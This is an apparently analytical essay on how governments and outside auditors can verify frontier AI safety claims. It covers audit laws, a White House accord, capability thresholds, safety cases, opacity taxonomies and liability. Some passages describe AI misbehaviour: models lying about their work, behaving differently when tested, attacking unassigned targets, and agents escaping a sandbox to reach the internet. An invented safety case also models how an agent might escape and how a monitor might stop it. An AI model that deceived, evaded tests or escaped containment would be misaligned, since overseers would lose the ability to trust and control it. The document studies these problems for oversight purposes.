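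Illinois' SB 315 requires a safety audit by an outside auditor. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) singles out Illinois as the state with this requirement and adds that California enacted laws in October 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors. The value of an audit depends on what the auditor checks. An auditor can readily confirm that a company ran the tests it promised in its framework, but it is much harder to determine whether those tests show the model to be safe. The public may assume that a clean audit establishes both.

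Congress could still change these requirements. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House on July 23, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would also have stopped states from adding their own requirements for audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors released a summary of a new version on November 19 that would preserve state laws that are more protective. The full text was not yet public. Keith (2026) confirms in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal law on December 2.

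### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes a June 2, 2026, executive order that set up a voluntary government review of certain frontier models before release. On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign.

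The companies agreed to four layers of checks. Internal controls should monitor a model during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from breaking into other systems. An internal team makes sure the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses them. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside assessor.

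Under the accord, an auditor can stage some forbidden actions and see whether the controls catch them, without having to predict everything the model might do. The accord also covers training, which a check at release misses. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or single method of testing, and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors also have some reason to be lenient if their clients can replace them.

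The companies met officials on December 3 to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before there are standards to audit against. Writing common standards also carries a legal risk, because plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits against the companies for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development.

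### The 21-instrument comparison

In a May 2026 position paper, Seth and Sankarapu asked whether outsiders could check the claims that such rules call for. They examined 21 instruments. Seventeen are laws, guidelines or international agreements adopted since 2019. They added the other four for comparison, including a vetoed California bill and companies' own frameworks.

For each instrument, they estimated how much access an auditor would need to produce acceptable evidence. They compared this with the access that outside evaluators such as AISI and METR routinely get under voluntary agreements, which is mostly the ability to query the model, sometimes with documents or limited internal information. They then gave each instrument a colour.

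| Rating | Meaning | Instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Partly green | Outsiders can routinely check some of the claims | 1 (Singapore's framework and AI Verify toolkit) |
| Amber | Outsiders could check the claims in part, or with better access | 16, including Article 55 of the EU AI Act |
| Red | The access needed is not in use at scale | 3 (the EU's rules for high-risk systems, SB 53 and the vetoed California bill) |
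| No rating | | 1 (a United Nations resolution) |

Singapore did best because its toolkit mostly covers properties that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs. SB 53 did badly because, in Seth and Sankarapu's view, a meaningful report on catastrophic risk requires the developer to establish, for example, that its model won't escape control. The law accepts the developer's own tests and documents as evidence, but Seth and Sankarapu think these can't establish such a claim.

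The colours are weaker evidence than they look. Seth and Sankarapu assigned them all and checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text. They gave SB 53 and Article 55 the same access rating but different colours, so the difference must come from how they read the claims, not from access. They assessed SB 53 as if it required something close to a certificate that the model has no hidden objectives, but the law requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk. They also wrongly state that SB 53 has no civil penalties. Of the other two red instruments, one never became law, and the other, the EU's high-risk rules, won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

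Both authors also have a possible conflict of interest. They work at Lexsi Labs, which develops methods for explaining machine-learning models, and they propose that developers supply more evidence from model internals. Their proposal therefore deserves close scrutiny, though it calls for a voluntary trial, not a legal requirement.

They divide claims into those that behavioural tests can settle, such as claims about bias, and those that tests can't settle, such as the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. This division doesn't depend on the colours. But their summary of claim types leaves out the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which may be the one developers most often need to make. Elsewhere they treat narrow limits on capability as testable and limits on catastrophic capability as untestable, without saying where the boundary is.

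The mismatch between what the law requires and what would prove a model safe may be partly deliberate. Legislators often require an accountable process because they know that nobody can verify the outcome. This seems to be the best defence of SB 53, and it is reasonable as long as nobody treats the resulting report as proof of safety.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold lets a developer act without explaining how the model works. The developer decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and which safeguards each would require, then tests the model for those abilities. Because tests can miss abilities, a careful developer leaves a margin. If a score of 60% would signal danger, and better prompting has raised earlier models' scores by up to 20 points, the developer should add the safeguards at 40%.

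The developer can also add safeguards when tests are inconclusive, as OpenAI did when it said it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. This is the most useful feature of thresholds, because doubt then leads to more protection instead of a stalled decision.

A threshold covers only the dangers that somebody has thought to list. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, write that most risk standards for AI predate general-purpose models, that frameworks for anticipating misuse are immature, and that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. Thresholds also reveal little about a model's propensities, since a model may exceed its permissions without crossing any threshold. Crossing a threshold only triggers safeguards, which somebody then has to test.

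### Staged release and monitoring

A developer can release a model to a few customers first and widen access if nothing goes wrong. Unlike laboratory tests, this provides a sample of real use from which to estimate a failure rate. But developers choose early customers partly for being unlikely to attack the safeguards, so the estimate doesn't apply to people who will.

Monitoring after release limits how long a failure lasts:

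expected harm = failures per day × days until someone stops them × harm per failure

If a fault does a little harm 1,000 times a day, finding it in two days instead of 20 prevents 18,000 harmful incidents. Fast detection works well for something like the GPT-4o update, where OpenAI could restore the old version. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, fast detection doesn't help the first victims, and the developer of an open-weight model can't switch off the copies people have downloaded.

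In *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity*, Pinacho-Davidson (2026) proposes shifting most of the auditing to the products that companies build on a model. An auditor would first scan the model through ordinary conversation and rate each fault by how bad the answer is and how easily someone can provoke it. The auditor would then study the product, including its users, its data and the rules of its industry, to estimate how much harm the fault could do there. Manipulating a user, for example, would matter more in a counselling service than in a tool that sorts invoices.

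This advice is sensible for a hospital or bank that can't get information from the model's developer, and it gives reviewers a stated use to assess, as they have with medical devices. It helps less with deciding whether to release the model itself, because someone who wants help with a weapon can use the general chatbot directly, and a hospital's audit wouldn't cover that use.

### Outside and embedded evaluators

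Outside evaluators usually get a nearly finished model shortly before release. They have less incentive than the company to find it safe, and may try things that its staff didn't. But they can't see what went wrong during training, and the developer may change the model after they test it.

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but inside the developer, with continuing access to its models and people. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to the idea in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

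An embedded evaluator could follow a model from training through internal use to release. Suppose a test in March shows the model lying about its work, and a test in April shows no lying. Someone who first visited in May would see no sign of the problem. The embedded evaluator might be able to tell from the records whether the developer had corrected the cause or had only penalised lies until the test no longer caught them. She could also confirm that the model on sale is the one the developer tested.

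Embedding an evaluator in a company mainly helps with secrecy. She learns what the company knows about the model, but the company can't explain the model either. She may also become less independent, since she works beside the people she is judging and depends on them for access. Her reports would be much more credible if an agreement let her publish unwelcome findings and stopped the company from removing her for doing so.

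### Safety cases

A safety case combines such evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can see where the argument is weakest. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea to training, a stage that most release rules don't cover.

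The following case, which is invented and not OpenAI's, shows how an argument about training might work. The main claim is that an agent will not damage anybody else's systems during a training run. The developer supports it with two smaller claims:

1. The agent can't get out of its test environment. Security staff tried 60 times to break out and failed every time.
2. If it does get out, a monitor will stop it before it does any damage. Staff staged 300 escapes and the monitor stopped all of them.

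By the 3/n rule, the first barrier probably fails in fewer than 5% of attempts and the second in fewer than 1%. If the two fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets past both is at most:

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

Even a small chance of a damaging escape per attempt adds up if the agent tries often. At the rate given in the argument, 10,000 attempts in a run could lead to five damaging escapes. The barriers also may not be independent, because one mistake in setting up the network could both open a route out and disconnect the monitor. In the worst case, every attempt that defeats the monitor also defeats the isolation, so the chance per attempt is as high as 1% and the same run could lead to 100 damaging escapes.

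The staged attempts may also differ from real ones. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July through a previously unknown flaw in software that stored downloaded packages, according to Hardwareluxx. Sixty attempts by people who didn't know of the flaw could easily all have failed.

An argument like this assumes that the model may try to escape and relies on the barriers around it, so nobody has to interpret the weights. Researchers call this approach AI control. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control limits the risk only while the barriers hold, whereas laws often require information about the model itself. Their objection is right for released models, which customers connect to systems the developer has never seen, and even stronger for open weights, which have no barriers around them. During training and internal use, the developer owns the barriers and can keep testing them, so a control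 argument is probably the strongest evidence it can offer now.

A safety case can also mislead. The developer chooses the claims, collects the evidence and wants to release the model, and a well-organised document can make weak evidence look stronger. The case is more credible if a critic has been paid to attack it and the developer publishes the objections it couldn't answer.

### Requiring evidence from inside the model

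None of these substitutes shows that a model lacks a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu therefore want outside evaluators to examine model internals as well, and they describe a trial in enough detail for two laboratories to run it:

1. The developer makes a claim that an evaluator can test, such as that the model reliably refuses detailed help with making biological weapons.
2. Besides the refusal rate, it supplies a linear probe that recognises such requests from the model's activations, an experiment showing which parts of the model the refusals depend on, and a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training.
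3. An independent body sets minimum results in advance. The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95, for example.
4. The evaluator repeats the work in a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights secret.
5. She has a fixed budget, perhaps one day on a single advanced chip, so that neither side can keep trying until it gets the result it wants.
6. She publishes the outcome even if she couldn't reproduce the developer's results.

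Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller experiments of this kind are already feasible on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. For models with more than about 405 billion weights, sealed environments cannot run the full set of experiments at a reasonable cost.

One objection to the trial is that the methods are too immature. White-box tools did worst on AuditBench's hardest targets, and probes can raise many false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Seth and Sankarapu answer that this is why the trial should be voluntary. They are more concerned that regulators would replace one kind of weak evidence with another that looks more scientific. To guard against this, they would require three lines of evidence to agree. That helps only if the three can fail separately, but all of them might start from the same example requests, and all three could then miss a request unlike those examples.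 Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe.

The trial's scope is a bigger limitation. Its example is a claim about refusals, which ordinary tests already measure fairly well. The trial only covers claims that an evaluator can judge from a set of examples, so "the model answers honestly when asked about its own work" might qualify, but "the model has no hidden objective" would not. Even a completely successful trial could therefore leave the claim that inspired it unverified.

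It would still be worth running, because outside evaluators would learn how often the methods fail when they use them. A legal requirement would be premature, since developers would optimise for whatever the law measured and officials would have no error rates to help them interpret a pass.

Seth and Sankarapu also propose that the law state what each kind of evidence can support, which legislators could do without waiting for the trial. A developer reporting under SB 53 could then write that its tests found no sign of a dangerous capability and estimate how often such tests would miss one, but it could not write that the model lacks the capability. If the internal methods don't work, Seth and Sankarapu think governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to substantiate.

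## Why experts count this as a separate governance problem

When Seth and Sankarapu advise governments to narrow the claims that developers must substantiate, they accept that some of the evidence doesn't exist. That gap is a governance problem of its own only if it would remain after companies became open and regulators became well staffed. Bengio and colleagues provide the fullest classification of the difficulties involved, with ten challenges in four categories:

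| Category | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Gaps in scientific understanding | Training objectives capture only part of what developers want; nobody can reliably explain a model's outputs; tests before release are a poor guide to real use |
| Information asymmetries | Developers disclose little about their training data; outsiders can't afford to repeat the work |
| Market failures | Competition rewards speed over caution; it is unclear whether existing liability law suits these models |
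| Institutional design and coordination | Models change faster than laws; many products depend on a few models; harms cross borders |

Scientific gaps roughly correspond to opacity from complexity, and information asymmetries to opacity from secrecy. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers would still lack information that developers hold even if scientists closed the gaps in understanding. For somebody who has to approve a model, it matters more whether the scientific gaps would remain if developers disclosed everything. Bengio and colleagues don't say outright that the gaps would remain, but they imply it by reporting that developers themselves cannot always predict what behaviours training will produce.

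Besides secrecy and complexity, the category of information asymmetries includes cost, an obstacle that more money would remove. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Even a university that knew exactly how such a model was trained couldn't afford to train it twice, with and without one component, to see which behaviours that component caused.

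More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to advise on this work, which gives its classification some authority. But the work makes no policy recommendations, and listing scientific gaps separately doesn't imply that they need their own law or agency.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma" when they must decide about a model before they have clear evidence of its risks. They may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

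Suppose a safeguard would cost $1 billion a year and prevent a $30 billion disaster, but a regulator can't tell whether the yearly chance of the disaster is 1% or 10%. If she acts and the chance is 1%, the safeguard costs on average $700 million a year more than it saves. If she waits and the chance is 10%, the average loss is $2 billion a year more than the safeguard would have cost.

Regulators face similar choices over new pesticides, but a pesticide usually stays the same while scientists study it. During a three-year study of a chatbot, the developer would probably replace the model several times.

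The regulator's best response depends on why she is uncertain. If the developer knows the chance is 1% and hasn't told her, she can order it to hand over its evidence. If the developer doesn't know either, the same order will get her a more detailed account of its uncertainty. In that case, she has to pay for research, require a safeguard that works at either probability, or accept the risk.

### From auditing decisions to predicting capabilities

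The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, held a forum on overseeing AI in September 2020. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that the 23 experts who took part named three separate obstacles to using and auditing AI in government: a lack of expertise, limited understanding of how the systems reach decisions, and limited access to systems bought from companies. These are close to Burrell's three forms of opacity.

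The participants also said that most AI systems are hard to analyze directly even when an auditor has the software, the data and the trained network, a case that Bengio and colleagues leave implicit.

Their remedies were stronger for the lack of expertise and limited access than for limited understanding. For the lack of expertise, they suggested hiring specialists and working with universities. For limited access, they suggested contracts that guarantee access to test results and other key information. They cited Canada, whose government keeps the right to examine and test proprietary systems it uses for automated decisions. For limited understanding, they mostly recommended better records, closer cooperation with developers, and tools that generate explanations. Records can show who chose the training data and why, but not how the trained model will behave. One participant said that auditors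 needed a project's data scientists to interpret its algorithms for them, which helps only if the data scientists understand the algorithms themselves.

The forum focused mainly on systems that advise on particular decisions, such as whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. In 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues moved the discussion to general-purpose models in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and a developer may not discover them until after release. A reviewer of such a model has to work out what it can do, which is harder than explaining a decision it has already made.

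Dario Amodei admitted more broadly in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers do not understand how their own models work. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems through interpretability by 2027. Anthropic does a lot of interpretability research, so he had an interest in presenting it as urgent. But a company gains little by telling customers that it doesn't understand its product, so the admission itself is more credible.

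### What expert surveys asked

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that these companies should assess a model's risks before release, and 98% that they should have third parties audit it. Nobody disagreed with the risk assessment, which scored 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2. Notifying a government body before release scored only 0.9, so respondents supported examining models more strongly than involving the state.

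Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts how well 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk, including biological weapons and disruption of critical services. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that pre-release third-party audits would be effective, and 70% to 86% agreed that pre-release risk assessments would be. Almost all (98%) considered the audits technically feasible.

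This is weaker evidence than it looks against the claim that nobody can vouch for a model. Uuk and colleagues list as a limitation that their study assumes each measure would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. Accepting that assumption means accepting much of the ability in dispute. An audit can also be feasible and worthwhile because it catches some dangerous models, even if it can't show that the others are safe.

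The largest recent survey is a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and revise. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts rated 24 risks, assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, for example over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues caution that such figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

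The 24 risks come from a catalogue by Peter Slattery and colleagues, which lists a lack of transparency or interpretability as a separate risk. The panel did not rate it among the five most severe. This may be because opacity is harmful mainly when it hides other risks, such as dangerous capabilities, and the experts rated those risks directly.

None of the three surveys included a question about whether anybody can rule out a severe harm before release. They show that experts want examination, but not whether they think it can succeed. The works also share contributors. Anderljung co-wrote the 2023 survey and informally reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*. Stephen Casper and Ben Bucknall helped write that report, are co-authors of the Delphi study, and have written papers on how much access auditors need. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than the number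 of names suggests.

### The argument in four steps

The case for a separate problem depends more on its reasoning than on a count of experts. It goes like this:

1. Approving a model before release requires somebody who can vouch for how it will behave.
2. For the largest learned models, nobody can do this, including the developer.
3. Disclosure, better incentives and more skilled regulators would not give anybody that ability.
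4. The problem therefore needs remedies of its own.

The claim about approval is true, but it applies to only part of governance. A regulator can order a developer to switch off a model that the regulator doesn't understand, as Rost points out, and can fine the developer for breaking its own promises. An approver can also vouch for a product without explaining how it works. As the comparison with medicines showed, a trial can justify approval when the product and its use are well defined. For a general-purpose model, however, the approver lacks a trustworthy upper limit on rare, severe harms.

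The claim that nobody can vouch for these models is too strong unless it refers to that limit, because testers can measure error rates on representative tasks and can prove that a capability is present. But even ordinary reliability is harder to establish than it looks. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. They also report that users could get past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. They conclude that computer scientists "cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances" that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. The claim might need revising if Anthropic met Amodei's goal.

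The third step consists of three claims, the most important of which concerns disclosure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors deep, secure access to non-public information so they can check developers' claims and judge their systems and practices against standards. This would remove much of the secrecy and bring auditors up to the developer's level of knowledge, but that knowledge can itself be limited, as OpenAI's attempt to explain GPT-4o's flattery shows. The experience with open-weight models is similar.

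Disclosure may provide more assurance than this suggests, however, because a reviewer can learn about a model from its training data without reading its weights. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. If a developer showed a reviewer that it had removed the relevant virology papers, the reviewer would have some reason, even before testing, to think the model can't help with a virus. The filter may have missed some papers, though, and a model with internet access could look up what it hadn't learned. Training data is therefore good supporting evidence for claims that a model lacks a particular capability, which gives regulators a reason unrelated to copyright to demand it.

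Better incentives would lead developers to test their models more thoroughly. A company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival, and a law requiring every company to wait would remove that pressure. But a developer with no rivals and ten times the budget could run ten times as many tests and still not rule out a behaviour that the model exhibits only when it is not being tested.

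Incentives can't enable anyone to understand a model that is ready for release today, but over a longer period they may determine whether anyone develops that ability. *Brokerage in the Black Box* argues that models are opaque partly because companies and governments reward performance and speed over explainability. If so, a government could eventually get more understandable models by rewarding developers who build them.

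A regulator that hired the developer's best engineers would understand a model only about as well as the developer did when they worked there. Skill shortages are still a serious problem. Ariga (2023), in *Key Practices to Help Ensure Accountability in Federal Use of AI*, told the US Senate about a federal agency with more than 2,000 vacancies for people with digital skills. Skilled staff also find things that developers miss or play down, as in AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra.

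The argument therefore holds in a narrower form. Nobody can currently put a trustworthy limit on rare, severe harms from a general-purpose model, and the usual reforms would help but not solve this problem. Governments should therefore fund research into it and avoid rules that assume it is already solved. The argument doesn't show that they need a separate agency, since one office could both demand documents from developers and fund interpretability research. That research may fail, which would leave governments to limit what models may do, rely on barriers around them, or accept the risk.

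### Rost's six forms of opacity

Rost's claim that opacity changes in kind as models become more capable goes further than the four-step argument. He sorts opacity into six forms:

| Form | Source | Does disclosure cure it, according to Rost? |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company withholds information that people could understand | Yes |
| Complexity | There is too much for the overseer to review | Partly |
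| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn legal principles into technical rules out of public view | Partly |
| Epistemic | Nothing physical corresponds to what the inspector wants to verify | No |
| Adversarial | The model detects a test and changes its behaviour | No |
| Self-referential | The company being overseen also sets and marks the test | No |

He uses "complexity" to mean something different from the opacity from complexity discussed so far. His example is the FDA, which could review any one of its authorised AI devices but struggles to keep up with all of them, and more reviewers would help with that. Unreadable weights fit better under his epistemic form, which he illustrates by pointing out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but nobody can count a model's capabilities.

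The adversarial form is the most useful addition because it explains why an evaluator who has a model's weights and training logs may still not know how the model will behave in use.

The self-referential form seems to belong on a different list. Rost's example is companies' voluntary safety commitments, where the developer writes the standard, runs the test and interprets the result. That is a serious weakness, but a legislature can remove it by giving the job to an outsider, who would then face whatever secrecy and complexity remained. Rost's account of the epistemic form is also inconsistent. In his summary of the six forms, he says that disclosure can't cure it, but elsewhere he groups it with those that a change in information or institutions can improve.

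Rost derived the forms from six governance arrangements, which he rated himself on six political criteria, such as accountability, using his own framework. If capability strains oversight, the strain should increase as systems become more capable. He found strain or failure on three criteria for sentencing tools such as COMPAS, one for the FDA's regulation of devices, three for the EU AI Act, four for AISI and all six for companies' voluntary commitments. The FDA oversees more sophisticated products than COMPAS with less strain, probably because it has legal powers and long experience. Rost accepts that ranking the arrangements by institutional maturity would fit his ratings about as well as ranking them by capability.

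Evidence on disclosure also suggests that the forms accumulate instead of replacing one another. Developers of very capable models still don't let outsiders verify that the model on sale is the one they tested, a problem that ordinary disclosure would fix. Rost allows that one arrangement can face several forms at once, and that seems the better way to read his scale. A regulator of the most capable models would need to deal with ordinary secrecy as well as the harder forms.

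### Safety as a property of the setting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that examining a model cannot establish its safety, however well people understand it. Their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* gives the example of a persuasive email, which might be honest marketing or part of a fraud, depending on who sends it and why. The model that writes the email lacks that information. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in the filters that catch fraudulent email.

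If they are right, an approver who could read every weight would still not know whether releasing the model was safe. One way to set out what she needs is:

expected harm = chance that a situation arises × chance that the model acts dangerously in it × harm if it does

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the chance of a given situation arising and the size of the resulting harm depend mostly on the world outside the model. Better email filters, for example, reduce the harm without any change to the model's weights. But the chance that the model acts dangerously in that situation also depends on the model, and nobody can work out that chance from the weights. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated targets it had not been told to attack, so the attacks did not require a user with malicious intent.

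Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is a good reason to spend less of a safety budget on teaching models to refuse requests and more on protecting the likely targets. If they are right, approval before release is also harder, because the approver has to consider combinations of a model and a setting, and the model's behaviour is no easier to predict. The two views are compatible enough that Kapoor helped write the *International AI Safety Report* and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers, though neither necessarily endorses all of it.

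### Requiring readable models

Rudin's best evidence for using readable models in high-stakes decisions is a rule that fits on a card, uses only age, sex and number of previous offences, and predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. In such cases, the public gains nothing from the use of an opaque model.

She also proposes a rule that a regulator could enforce, which is that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs as well. A milder version would make anyone selling an opaque model report how well readable methods do on the same task. This reporting requirement is sensible for lending or sentencing. It puts the burden of proof on the seller and would show how often people use opaque models when readable ones would work as well.

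A general-purpose model has no readable substitute, but a regulator could apply Rudin's rule to particular uses and stop a bank from using a chatbot to score loan applicants when a short formula does as well. That would reduce the problem, but it would not settle whether to release the chatbot. Commercial pressure also discourages companies from changing voluntarily. *Brokerage in the Black Box* gives the example of Tesla, which relies on opaque neural networks for automated driving instead of more modular or rule-based designs, despite repeated safety controversies.

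### Liability after harm

Others would let companies release what they like and make them pay for the damage. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that this works better than regulation when the company knows more about the risk than the regulator does, can afford to pay for the harm, and is likely to be sued. AI developers know more about their models than regulators do. Strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took reasonable care, also means a court doesn't have to decide what the developer should have foreseen in a model that nobody understands.

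The argument for liability is strong for ordinary harms. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice to thousands of people, its developer has a reason to find the fault because it may have to pay them, and no official has to predict the fault. Bengio and colleagues note that some experts expect liability to play a key role in protecting victims. They add that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility may be hard to assign because it could lie with the model's developer, the company that built a product on it, the business that used the product, or the user.

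For the largest harms, a company's ability to pay is the main limit on liability. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage, and its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is only $100 million a year. A developer that weighs only its own losses would refuse to spend $200 million a year to remove the risk, although doing so would save society a net $300 million a year.

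In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed correcting this with punitive damages in smaller cases. If the same fault caused ten minor incidents a year, a court could add $40 million to the award in each, and the extra $400 million would restore the missing incentive before any disaster happened. This addresses the problem of bankruptcy, but to arrive at $40 million, the court needs to know that the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. If the chance were one in 100,000, the right addition would be $400,000. An insurer setting the developer's premium would need the same number, and neither the court nor the insurer can get it from the model or the developer.
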